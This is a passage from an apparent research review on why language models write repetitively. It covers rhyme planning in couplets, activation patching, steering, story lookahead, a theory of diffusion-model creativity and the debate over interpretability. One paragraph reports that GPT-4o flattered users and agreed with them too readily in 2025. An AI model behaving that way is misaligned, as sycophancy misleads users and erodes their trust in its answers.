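Knowing where something happens in a model also doesn't necessarily show researchers where to intervene. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites a study by Hase and colleagues, who edited facts in a model called GPT-J. They found that an edit's success was "essentially unrelated" to where causal tracing, a form of activation patching, had located the fact. Similarly, a good layer for restoring variety may not be the layer where it was lost.

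By these standards, CreativityNeuro changes behaviour, but its failed attempt to protect factual knowledge casts doubt on whether it has located anything. Selective Layer Restoration gives stronger evidence of a location, because the checks on Llama and Gemma show that some layers matter more than others. The conflict feature is located more precisely, but it relates to a vocabulary habit in one model rather than to the loss of variety.

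None of these studies explains a loss of variety. For the river metaphor, an explanation would identify the features that become active when a model reads a request for a metaphor about time, trace how they make "river" more likely than "thief", and show what post-training changed in that process. Researchers could then predict which metaphor the model would use instead if they suppressed one of those features. They have come closer to such an explanation for rhyme, where the target word is much easier to identify.

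## Whether models plan ahead when they write verse

Rhyme is convenient for interpretability research because researchers know roughly where the rhyming word will fall and can check it against a pronouncing dictionary. A model could improvise, writing the second line of a couplet word by word and finding a rhyme only at the end, or it could plan, choosing the rhyme first and then writing a line that leads to it. Both methods can produce the same couplet, so researchers have to look inside the network to tell which one a model used.

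### The carrot and the rabbit

The best-known experiment is in Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024, to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the team had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead.

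"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" traced the computation with a transcoder that had 30 million features. Features for the rhyming sound were active on "it", the last word of the first line. Those features then activated others for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features raised the probability of "rabbit" at the end of that line.

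The researchers then tested this trace by altering the model itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, it wrote a line ending in "habit". When they suppressed the features for both "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green" from another poem, the line ended in "green", which doesn't rhyme. The same change at any other token did not affect the final word.

The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features activated other features that are typically active before phrases such as "like a", which helps explain why the line contains a comparison. With "rabbit" suppressed, the comparison disappeared and the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit".

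The researchers then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". This shows that the model can write towards a word injected at the line break, but it doesn't show how often the model plans a word there without intervention. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. In the other half, the transcoder may have lacked the right features, or the model may have improvised. They describe their case studies as existence proofs and say that their tracing method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try.

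### What counts as a plan

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts a model as planning only if it does both forward and backward planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to choose earlier words that allow the later word to follow. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) sets a stricter test, under which the representation must influence every word leading up to the planned one.

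A simple case is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over the more common "a", a model needs some information about the noun that will follow. Hanna and Ameisen studied five Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always wrote "a", and only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active before the article. Switching off such features made "an" less likely. In cases where a model had failed to write "an", multiplying them by five made it more likely.

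This plan extends only one word past the article, whereas the rhyme in a couplet is typically about eight tokens away when the second line begins.

### Where the rhyme is stored

Any model that rhymes must get the sound from the end of the first line, but it may not need to store a plan at the line break. While writing the second line, it can attend to any earlier token, including the word it has to rhyme with.

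In *What's the Plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues compared steering at two positions, the last word of a couplet's first line and the line break after it, in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To change the rhyme from "-ing" to "-ight", they took the average difference between the activations for the two kinds of line and added 1.5 times that difference at a single token. Steering at the last word worked in every model, and most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. The researchers conclude that planning is universal in models with at least 1 billion parameters.

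The last-word results are too weak to support that conclusion. Changing the activation at "wing" to resemble the one for "light" is much like changing the word in the prompt. An improvising model that retrieved the sound only when it reached the rhyme would respond the same way. The line break is a better test, because a change there can affect the rhyme only if the model uses information it has already moved to that position.

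In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested what models store at the line break and whether the models use it. They studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They first trained probes to predict the rhyming word from activations. Probes predicting eight tokens ahead in ordinary text did no better than guessing from word frequencies, but probes at the line break in couplets did far better. In the largest model of each family, the line-break probes also beat probes at the first word of the second line, by 38 percentage points in Gemma 3 27B. The probe results alone suggest that all three families plan.

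Ma and Rui then turned to activation patching. They used pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". The table shows how often a patch from the other line switched the rhyme when they patched one token in all layers at once:

| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
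| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma 3 27B used the rhyme information at the line break. In the other four models, a probe could read the information there, but replacing it changed almost nothing.

A model's activations can contain information that the model doesn't use, because attention copies information from one position to another. If the line break attends strongly to the word before it, the activation at the line break will contain that word's sound, even if no later step uses the copy. When the model needs a rhyme, it can still get the sound from the original word. A probe can detect the copy equally well whether or not the model uses it.

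In Gemma 3 27B, the rhyme information moves from the last word to the line break partway through the network. Patching the last word worked in the early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30, just as patching the line break began to work. The line-break patch had its largest effect in layer 33, where the model switched rhymes in 63% of its lines. Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Patching any one of these heads at the line break had no measurable effect. When they patched the other line's rhyme into all five together, the model switched rhymes in 57% of its lines, about 90% of the peak effect. Patching random sets of heads had no effect.

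These figures come from only five pairs of lines, and the 95% confidence interval for the peak runs from 48% to 78%. Ma and Rui acknowledge that the line break might influence the rhyme only when someone inserts information there. However, the last word loses its influence around layer 30, which suggests that the later layers normally rely on the line break instead.

### No plan found in the smallest models

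*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) originally reported that Anthropic's line-break result also held in two small open models, but a note added in July 2026 corrects that claim. The prompt was a four-line poem that stopped just before its final word, at "And found a hidden passage". Adding a feature for "around" raised the probability of that word from almost zero to 46%, but only at the last token of the prompt, which was not the line break. Changes at the line break had no effect. The increase doesn't require the model to have a plan, because the feature was added immediately before the model picked the next word.

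Jacopin's *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) ended the prompt at the line break, so the models had to write the whole final line. With the "around" feature added there, Gemma 2 2B began 703 of 720 lines with "around", but the rhyme did not change. One line, "Around the beach he soon found out", still rhymed with "about" in the line above.

Jacopin also replaced Gemma's entire activation at the line break with one from a poem that differed only in its rhyme word. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 of 1,260 without the replacement, a difference that chance could explain. The two poems' activations at the line break differed measurably, so the network had encoded something about the preceding word there without using it to choose the rhyme.

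Jacopin describes the line-break plan as "not recovered" rather than refuted. The four models he studied had 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, and he takes Claude 3.5 Haiku to be at least a hundred times larger. He searched for features that directly promote a rhyming word, so he could have missed a plan stored in some other form. Lindsey and colleagues instead worked backwards from a finished line. The patching test avoids this problem, but he could run it only on Gemma because Llama rhymed too rarely. Even Gemma rhymed in only 20% to 42% of lines on those prompts.

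### Whether the line leads up to the rhyme

Storing a rhyme early would not improve a poem much unless it also shaped the rest of the line. Maar and colleagues tested for this backward planning by taking a second line such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", deleting the first line and the final word, and having the model fill in the gap. All the models supplied a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, even though they could no longer see the first line. This suggests that the earlier words in the second line were chosen to lead to the rhyme. Lines written while a model was steered toward a new rhyme led to that rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to the original one.

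In one couplet, the effect appears well before the rhyme. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steering at the line break towards "-ight" changed this to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". After "above", the model's score (logit) for "bathed" minus its score for "where" was −14.5 without steering and 3.39 with it. Steering therefore changed the odds from about two million to one in favour of "where" to about 30 to one in favour of "bathed".

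They then left the model unsteered and copied in only the steered outputs of two attention heads. The difference became 2.06, so the two heads accounted for

(2.06 + 14.5) / (3.39 + 14.5) ≈ 93%

of the change. In three other couplets, the same heads accounted for between 59% and 89%. This is good evidence that Gemma 2 9B can adjust the middle of a line to suit its rhyme, although it comes from only four examples.

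Hanna and Ameisen found much less backward planning in Qwen3. In the couplets they traced, the larger models began the second line with little sign of a plan. Partway through, features that signal the approaching end of a line became active and made the model attend back to the end of the first line, which carried the rhyme sound into the second. After "Fury burns where calm once stayed", for instance, the model picked up the "-ayed" sound during the second line and eventually wrote "laid".

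The researchers also suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and added those from another couplet. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from both the steered and original lines, then steered the model towards the new rhyme again. The model reached the new rhyme about equally often from either line, so the words that steering had changed in the middle of the line did not make the new rhyme easier to reach.

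The two teams' results are compatible because their tests differ in sensitivity. Maar and colleagues deleted the first line, so only the second line could suggest a rhyme, and they counted any advantage over chance. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and the steering in place, which could have hidden a small contribution from the second line. A model could also pass the deletion test by choosing its rhyme only a few words before the end. Hanna and Ameisen found some short-range plans like this in the larger models, but only in a small minority of couplets. For example, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night".

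### Why the studies reach different conclusions

Much of the disagreement is about the word "planning". Maar and colleagues and Ma and Rui both found that changing the activation at the last word redirects the rhyme in most models, while changing it at the line break does so in very few. They agree that Gemma 3 27B is one of those few and that Qwen3 32B is not. Maar and colleagues call the last-word effect planning. Ma and Rui require the line break to carry the rhyme, so they count only one of their 14 models as planning. Their definition excludes more ways a model could improvise, but it could also miss a plan stored at the last word.

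Model size explains some of the remaining differences. Hanna and Ameisen found that forward planning grew stronger with size within the Qwen3 family, and Jacopin found no plan in much smaller models, which fits that trend. Yet Llama 3.1 70B doesn't use the line break, while the much smaller Gemma 2 9B does. Something about architecture or training must also matter, but nobody has identified it. Outside researchers can't settle the question by repeating the experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, because its weights are private.

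Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning is rare because pretraining does little to encourage it. When a model fails to predict "an", the training text still supplies the word, and "accountant" is then easy to predict. Nagarajan and colleagues similarly argue that next-token training is a poor way to teach a model to choose a punchline first. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own words, so a bad set-up can lower its reward. Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models generally had higher planning scores than their base versions, which is consistent with this idea, but they did not test which part of post-training was responsible.

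### From rhymes to plots

Stories require planning over far more than one line. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, had four open models of 24 to 32 billion parameters write 2,000 stories from the prompt "Write a long story". Another model divided the stories into 23,355 events and labelled each one by whether it changed something within a character, between characters or in the outside world. The researchers then trained probes to predict the labels of later events from the activations at the end of each event.

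The probes predicted at least the next four events better than guessing from overall frequencies. But a good reader can guess what is coming from the text. If two characters have just quarrelled, for instance, the next few events are likely to involve their relationship. Jung and colleagues therefore trained similar predictors on numerical summaries of the text alone. The probes reliably beat these only for the next event, so the longer-range predictions may reflect what was already likely given the story so far.

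They also tried to change the plots by steering. In OLMo 3.1 32B, moderately strong steering along a direction for changes between characters raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and steering the opposite way lowered it by 24. In Gemma 4 31B, steering in either direction reduced the share at higher strengths and often ruined the text, even though probes had predicted events best in that model. A strong probe result therefore doesn't guarantee control over a story. Steering can fail for many reasons, so this result doesn't prove that Gemma ignores the information.

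These labels are also very broad. A wedding and a betrayal both change something between characters, so a model could predict the label without knowing the plot. Two other studies found limited foresight in prose. *ParaScopes* (2025) found that Llama 3.2 3B's activations between paragraphs of its own text held about as much information about the next paragraph as that paragraph's first 5 to 10 tokens, and only weak signs of a longer outline. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) examined written reasoning and found longer foresight only in tasks whose steps follow a regular pattern.

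None of this limits the planning a model can do in writing, such as listing possible rhymes or outlining a plot before drafting.

### A planned rhyme can still be a cliché

Rhyming has a clear test of success, as does writing a ten-word sentence that ends in "telescope", a task in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026). The model in that study almost always hit the target length exactly when the target was ten words or fewer. Training can reward success at such tasks, and researchers can measure it, without anyone judging whether the result is worth reading.

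A planned rhyme can still be unoriginal. Claude 3.5 Haiku planned "rabbit" before it wrote the second line, but that was an obvious choice after a first line that mentioned a carrot. In the injection test, a verse about a bot named Claude "who tried to be helpful and green" counted as a success because it ended in the injected word. Early planning could even make verse more predictable if models usually choose the most likely rhyme and fit the rest of the line to it, but these studies did not test that.

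None of the rhyme studies asked readers to rate the poems, so they provide no evidence that planning improves quality. The closest result is from Maar and colleagues, who found that models with higher planning scores also rhymed more reliably. Hanna and Ameisen had Claude check whether prose generated under steering was coherent, and Jacopin counted repeated words, but those checks were meant to catch damage from the interventions. A direct test would be to collect couplets from one model, separate those with an active planned-word feature at the line break from those without, and ask readers to compare the two groups blind. The couplets would need to be on similar subjects, because a transcoder may be better at detecting plans for common words.

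Poor rhyme planning is also unlikely to explain why assistants' writing is so similar. Instruction tuning tends to raise planning scores, but Karouzos and colleagues found that post-training removed most of the variety from Olmo 3's stories. The comparison is indirect because the two findings come from different models, but it suggests that a model can get better at planning toward an ending while its endings become more alike.

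Planning a theme or a surprise differs from planning a rhyme. A theme has no fixed position in the text and can't be checked against a dictionary, and a surprise depends on what the reader expects. The stories that Russell and colleagues analysed tended to have a single plot, a stated theme and an ending driven by the protagonist's choices. Such stories don't read as aimless, so their weakness may come more from the model's choice of ending than from an inability to prepare for one.

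## Whether anyone can yet say why: the dispute and the limits of the tools

Researchers disagree about whether anyone can yet explain why machine writing is weak, partly because they expect different things from an explanation. Image generation is a useful comparison because one theory of it predicts individual outputs. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) derives this theory for small networks that produce pictures unlike any in their training data.

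### How small image models make new pictures

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In training, a program shrinks the pixel values of a real image towards zero and adds random noise, and the network learns which way to adjust each pixel to get back to a likely image. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network's adjustments over many steps.

A network that learned this task perfectly would never make anything new. The ideal direction at each step, known as the score, is

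Σ w(φ) (√a φ − x) / (1 − a)

where x is the noisy image, φ runs over the training images, w(φ) is the probability that x began as φ, and a rises from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (no noise). Suppose there are only two training images, each a single pixel, one black (−1) and one white (+1), and the current pixel is at 0.2. At a = 0.5, the probability that it began as white is 64%. At a = 0.9, the same pixel would be 98% likely to have begun as white. The pull towards white moves the pixel closer to white, which strengthens the pull, until the pixel is exactly white. With full-sized images, this feedback carries the whole picture to a single training image. Any originality must therefore come from the network's failure to learn the task perfectly.

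Kamb and Ganguli identify two constraints that make the network fail in a useful way. The networks they study are convolutional, so they calculate the push on each pixel from a small neighbourhood around it and use the same calculation everywhere in the image. The first constraint, locality, means that distant parts of a picture can move towards different training images. The second, equivariance, means that a patch from one position in a training image can appear anywhere in the new one. The result is a mosaic in which each pixel matches the centre of whichever training patch most resembles its surroundings.

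The theory's simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and neighbourhoods of 3 × 3 pixels. The theory allows any picture in which every pixel has the majority colour of its neighbourhood. A lone black pixel on white is impossible, since eight of the nine pixels in its neighbourhood are white. A black stripe two pixels wide is possible, because each pixel in it has six black pixels in its neighbourhood, counting itself. In a 32 × 32 picture whose edges wrap around, horizontal stripes alone give about 4.9 million allowed pictures.

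To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave it and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the images they produced. They measured agreement by r², where 1 is a perfect match. They used four sets of small images (digits, clothes, everyday objects and faces). On each set, the median r² was between 0.90 and 0.96 for the network that the theory predicted better. The paper's abstract gives slightly higher figures for two of the sets.

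The theory also reproduces the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in the process, each push depends on an area less than about five pixels across, so a leg can form in one part of the picture without any information about the legs elsewhere. This is a full explanation of a creative failure, because it gives the cause and predicts which pictures will have the fault.

The theory applies to a narrow class of models, however. Kamb and Ganguli measured the size of the neighbourhood in the trained networks instead of deriving it. When they tested the theory on a network that also used attention, which connects distant parts of an image, the median r² fell to 0.77. A theory that allowed only copies of training images scored 0.48 on the same pictures. The network with attention often seemed to form a coherent object from the predicted mosaic, and Kamb and Ganguli leave a full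 account of attention to future work. The theory also covers only novelty, since it doesn't predict whether anyone would like the picture.

### What the equivalent for prose would be

A language model that fitted its training text perfectly would have a similar problem. Most long passages occur only once in that text, so after a few sentences of one, the model would recite the rest. Models can write new sentences because of the particular ways they fall short of a perfect fit. An equivalent theory for prose would identify the constraints that cause those shortfalls and predict, from the training data and the random draws, which metaphor a model will write.

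The formula for the best result of preference training is a small step in that direction. It predicts how much the share of outputs with a river metaphor will rise, but it takes the starting share and the reward as inputs, so it can't explain why the metaphor was common in the first place.

Prose is harder to predict than small images for several reasons. Language models rely on attention, so a word can depend on anything earlier in the text, and locality doesn't hold. Assistants also go through several stages of training with different objectives. Errors in predicting prose can also compound. If a theory predicts "thief" where the model writes "river", the rest of the predicted passage may be wrong too, whereas a pixel that is slightly too dark hardly changes a picture.

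Kamb and Ganguli worked out what a network should do given its training objective and design, then checked real networks against that prediction. They did not trace circuits through a trained network. Theory of this kind could also explain machine prose, with interpretability used mainly to test the theory.

### What exactly needs explaining

Kamb and Ganguli had an obvious measure of success in pixel values, but researchers have no agreed measure of how varied a set of texts is, and the choice of measure can reverse a finding. Schaeffer and colleagues ranked 12 metaphor topics from least to most varied. Time was the least varied by the average similarity of each model's answers, but it ranked 11th and 12th by two measures of how many different directions the answers spread in. Both rankings are accurate, because most answers about time are close to the river metaphor and the few others differ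 from it in many ways. A theory that explained the first ranking could completely fail to explain the second.

Stories have the same problem. Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3's stories lost much of their variety in meaning. They also used a classifier that judges whether texts contradict each other, where a score above 1 means that contradictions outweigh agreement. Every model's stories stayed above 1, so they still described different events or facts even though their overall meanings had become more alike.

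*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compares a model with the people or data it is supposed to represent. Its measure is the probability that two random answers from the model match, minus the same probability for those people or data. Suppose a model's metaphors for time are 80% rivers, 10% thieves and 10% weavers. Two of them match with probability 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66. Nobody has reliable figures for people's metaphors for time, but if they were 50%, 30% and 20%, two would match with probability 0.38, and the gap of 0.28 would be the amount to explain.

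The journalist Jasmine Sun came to think that the difficulty of measuring quality might be the easiest obstacle to overcome. In *why LLMs are bad writers but good editors* (2026), a summary of her essay on the subject for The Atlantic, she describes a 2023 study by Chakrabarty. Literary agents, professors and MFA students drew up 14 criteria for stories in the style of The New Yorker, including whether a story has turns that are "both surprising and appropriate". Sun reports that expert judges largely agreed when they applied the criteria, even on originality and characterisation.

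Those criteria suit one kind of magazine story, and a comic sketch or a fairy tale would need others. Each score also covers a whole story, while interpretability methods usually examine a network at particular tokens, so a researcher can't tell from a low score for subtext which token to look at.

### One trace and many stories

A single piece of writing can't show whether a model has lost variety. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that a model can collapse during reinforcement learning while its reward improves and every output scores well, because the usual measurements assess each output separately.

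Circuit tracing is similarly limited because a trace explains how a model produced one token in one text. That can be enough for the choice between "river" and "thief", because the network's probabilities at that token show how varied its choices would be. But in a story, the sameness may be spread over many small choices. Suppose a plot involves ten independent choices with two options each, and a model picks its favourite option 80% of the time. Two of its stories will agree on any one choice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so on average they will share about seven of the ten. If people picked the same favourites 60% of the time, two of their stories would share about five. A researcher who traced any one choice in the model would find a moderate preference and no obvious fault.

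Researchers could trace the same kind of choice in hundreds of stories and compare the results. But Lindsey and colleagues could trace only a minority of prompts well, so the stories that can be traced might not be typical.

### When the ability may be missing

Most interpretability experiments begin with something the model does. To study rhyme, researchers patched activations between two lines with different endings, both of which the model could rhyme. To study subtext the same way, they would need a scene in which the model leaves something important unsaid and a matching scene in which it states everything. If the model never writes the first kind of scene, they have no activation to copy. A search for a subtext feature could fail for the same reason, or because the autoencoder missed a feature that the model has.

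Fine-tuning might supply the missing half of the comparison. After Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on the work of particular novelists, expert readers came to prefer its prose. A researcher who repeated this with an open model could compare its activations before and after training, although many of the differences might have nothing to do with quality.

Some critics think that what's missing is outside the network. In *Why AI Is Incorrigibly Didactic* (2026), Adam Kirsch writes that AI writing "never challenges the way we think or see". He argues that people can find new ways of using language because they can appeal to their experience of reality, which is more fundamental than language. Sun also gives a lack of real-life experience as one of her reasons. If they are right, searching the network for a faulty part would not succeed, because every part could be working as well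 as its training allows.

The fine-tuning experiment counts against the idea that a writer needs experience to produce sentences that experts admire. It does not settle Kirsch's larger claim, because the models had learned from novelists who drew on their own experience. The researchers also told the models what should happen in each passage.

### Features with misleading labels

The label on a sparse autoencoder's feature may not describe what the feature does. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, tested this on the narrow vocabulary that each of three small assistants used to answer open questions such as "what fascinates you?" In Qwen3-1.7B, 82% of the answers to these questions contained at least one of eight nouns for mental or philosophical subjects, which almost never appeared in its answers to practical questions, such as how to change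 a tyre.

In each model, suppressing a single feature cut use of this vocabulary to 9–40% of its normal rate. A single feature can therefore strongly affect a repetitive habit.

The labels were less dependable. Researchers usually check a label by steering at only one strength. One Qwen feature seemed to represent disclaimers about being an AI, which appeared in 87.5% of the model's answers about its identity without steering. Strengthening the feature should have produced more disclaimers, but at a moderate strength the model began to replace them with the voice of a contemplative philosopher, and at twice that strength they disappeared. Only a minority of the philosophical answers were fully coherent, but a similar switch in Gemma 2 2B was clean.

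Testing features one at a time can also hide what they do together. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen could suppress any one of three features in Qwen without harming its recipes or tyre instructions. When they suppressed all three at once, the sentences stayed grammatical but had placeholders where the content should have been. Their detector found such placeholders in 7 of 72 texts, compared with 6 of 2,400 when they pushed the activations equally far in random directions.

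The damage from steering can also be hard to spot. Standard checks look for loops and unusual lengths, and some texts passed them even though their variety of words had fallen to a third of normal. Anyone who uses steering to study repetitive prose would need a better check, because steering itself can make prose repetitive.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give a more favourable account of sparse autoencoders. On an earlier benchmark, AxBench, simple methods had steered models better than sparse autoencoders did. Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that poor feature labels were partly to blame. They labelled features of Gemma 2 by matching their activity to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept only features that appeared to influence the output. GPT-4o then rated the steered texts for fluency, for following the instruction and for including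 the topic. With the new labels, steering worked nearly as well as light fine-tuning, but still worse than asking for the topic in the prompt.

The two papers are compatible. Jørgensen and Hansen show that careful labelling finds features that can introduce a topic, and they chose the best strength for each feature. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen show that the same feature may have a different effect at another strength or when combined with others. Neither paper shows that features cover everything a network represents, and Jørgensen and Hansen caution that the features are "not guaranteed to be an exhaustive list".

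Literary faults are also harder to label than topics. Users have tagged huge numbers of posts about baseball, but nobody has tagged fiction on that scale for unearned endings or missing subtext. Russell and colleagues' 304 questions about story structure could be a starting point. Researchers could look for features that are active when a narrator explains the theme, then suppress them by different amounts and ask readers whether the stories improve.

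### The strongest models are closed

Outside researchers can't examine the activations of GPT, Claude or Gemini models, because the companies keep the weights private. The experiments on layers, selected weights and rhyme mostly used open models with at most 70 billion parameters.

Large models are hard to study even for researchers who have access to them. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) describes DeepMind's attempt to find the parts of its 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that handled one task. The researchers spent months on the work, and the parts they identified did worse when they changed the format of the task slightly.

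Small open models are still useful stand-ins, because open and closed models share many of the narrative habits that Russell and colleagues found. But models can share a habit without sharing the mechanism behind it. For example, the largest Gemma and Llama models both rhyme, but they use different mechanisms to do it.

### Is the cause already known?

Karouzos and colleagues write that the "algorithmic causes are well-understood". Among other research, they cite the argument by GX-Chen and colleagues about weak penalties. Other work shows that DPO can lower the probability of rejected answers too far, and that the chat format itself can reduce variety. Yet in the same introduction they list two questions that "remain open": whether the loss of variety follows the training method or the training data, and whether written reasoning narrows a model's answers.

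These statements are consistent if "well-understood" means that researchers know several ways training can reduce variety. They don't know how much each one contributes in a particular assistant. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on stories beginning "Once upon a time". The instruction-tuned stories were much less varied under every prompting method, and larger instruction-tuned models were generally less varied than smaller ones. The known mechanisms don't obviously predict this effect of size. Model size does not appear in the preference-training formula, so a full account would have to explain why it matters.

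Sun attributes the weakness to developers, who have trouble evaluating good writing and put other goals first in post-training. A "Writing Evaluator" at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, told her that the job included counting exclamation marks to judge tone and grading fan fiction for "factuality". This is one worker's experience, but training a model on such scores would do little to improve its fiction. Lambert adds in Interconnects that a model would need a strong personality to write wonderfully.

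Other researchers describe the cause as an open question. Fortier and colleagues write that it "is unknown" how and where the collapse begins, but argue that models probably learn the sameness in pretraining. They suggest it may arise naturally from the training objectives. Hamilton and Mimno say that mode collapse "remains poorly understood". Word counts in the training data could not explain why 56% of Claude Haiku 4.5's stories had the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

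*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* tests whether collapse is inherent. If collapse comes from having too few examples of the desired answers, training on more of them should bring a model's variety closer to the target, whereas an inherent collapse might remain. Before fine-tuning, three of the four models repeated answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the comparison survey data did. On a separate set of problems, supervised fine-tuning brought all four models closer to the target. This is encouraging for tasks with a known target distribution, but fiction doesn't have one.

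### Four different questions

Much of this dispute comes from people answering different questions. The table applies four of them to a model that compares time to a river:

| Question | What an answer would contain | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Why did developers train it this way? | The goals, ratings and budgets behind the training | Interviews and informed opinion |
| Which training step made the river the default? | The river's share before and after each step, with the data held constant | Comparisons of training stages, and small fine-tuning experiments |
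| What in the network favours "river"? | The features and weights that raise it above "thief" | Layer restoration, which narrows the search but doesn't identify a circuit |
| Why did this answer use this sentence? | The probabilities and random draws at each word, and what produced those probabilities | Traces of a few rhymes, but none of a whole story |

Answering one question may do little to answer the others. The preference-training formula would give the same result for any network that could reach the optimum, whatever its layers computed. A complete map of the features behind "river" in a finished model would not show whether pretraining or supervised fine-tuning produced them. To find out, a researcher would need the same map for the base model.

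Fortier and colleagues call the origin unknown, and Karouzos and colleagues call the algorithmic causes well understood. These claims don't conflict, because the first concerns when the preference for particular images arose and the second concerns how training algorithms can strengthen a preference. Sun could be right about business priorities whichever of them is right about training.

Chance matters most for the last question. If a model gives "river" a probability of 85% and "thief" 15%, the immediate reason "thief" appears in one answer is the random draw. Studying the network might explain the 15%, but it won't reveal a deeper reason for that particular outcome. Kamb and Ganguli dealt with chance by giving the theory and the network the same starting noise. A researcher could do something similar for text by fixing the random draws and testing whether a theory predicts the words that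 follow.

### Whether to keep looking inside

Some researchers doubt that looking inside networks will ever provide good explanations. In the AI Frontiers essay, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott compare a language model to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following every molecule. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think it unlikely that anyone could reduce its behaviour to a paragraph. A short explanation would also leave out unusual cases, which are often the ones that matter.

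The theory of image models partly answers the argument about size. A few lines of mathematics can stand in for a trained network, but using them to make a picture requires searching the patches of the whole training set. A complicated system may have a short explanation if that explanation can refer to the system's training data.

Their argument is also weaker when applied to why models' writing is repetitive than to what makes writing good. If a model uses the same image in 85% of its answers, a simple account might capture that strong regularity. A surprising line that suits only one story is much more like the unusual cases that they expect short explanations to miss. Researchers may therefore explain why models repeat themselves long before they can explain why one sentence is better than another.

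Hendrycks and Hiscott support their case with a list of disappointing results. Some methods for highlighting the important parts of an image gave nearly the same result after researchers randomised layers of the network. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern until researchers tried a different set of sentences. The essay concludes that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". That goes too far, since researchers have used features that represent a planned word to predictably change the ending of a couplet and the words leading up to it.

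They would prefer to study patterns of activity across many neurons and use them to control behaviour. Schapiro and colleagues tried this kind of steering on creative tasks, with mixed results.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts responds to general scepticism about interpretability. He argues that biologists have not given up on understanding living things, and neural networks should be easier to understand because people design and build them. He also gives examples of analysis that led to better models. For instance, research on how language models keep track of word order led to improved methods that helped models handle much longer texts.

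But Potts concedes that interpretability has not yet done much for AI safety, and his main example resembles the problem with prose. In 2025, GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively and agree with them too readily. People noticed this from its behaviour, and OpenAI corrected it by changing the model's post-training and standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody identified a circuit responsible for it. Developers might likewise stop a model from writing about lighthouses so often by changing its training data, without learning why it did so.

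In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind report moving away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They say that sparse autoencoders copy a network's activations with errors that show "no signs of going away". Another obstacle is self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate when a researcher disables one part. A model might therefore still write about rivers after a researcher suppresses its "river" feature, even if that feature normally matters a great deal.

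The team now prefers to test understanding with specific tasks and to try simple methods first. One suggested task is to find the smallest change to a prompt that alters a model's behaviour in a predicted way. Fortier and colleagues did something close to this when they made river metaphors rarer by changing the examples in a base model's prompt. An explanation based on the network's internals would have to help researchers predict such changes better than they could by only experimenting with prompts.

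Like Peng and colleagues, the team values sparse autoencoders mainly for discovering things nobody expected. For a known target, it recommends building a dataset instead. Repetitive images are a known target, since researchers can list the river metaphors and lighthouses in advance. Sparse autoencoders are better suited to investigating a vague complaint, such as that a story feels lifeless.

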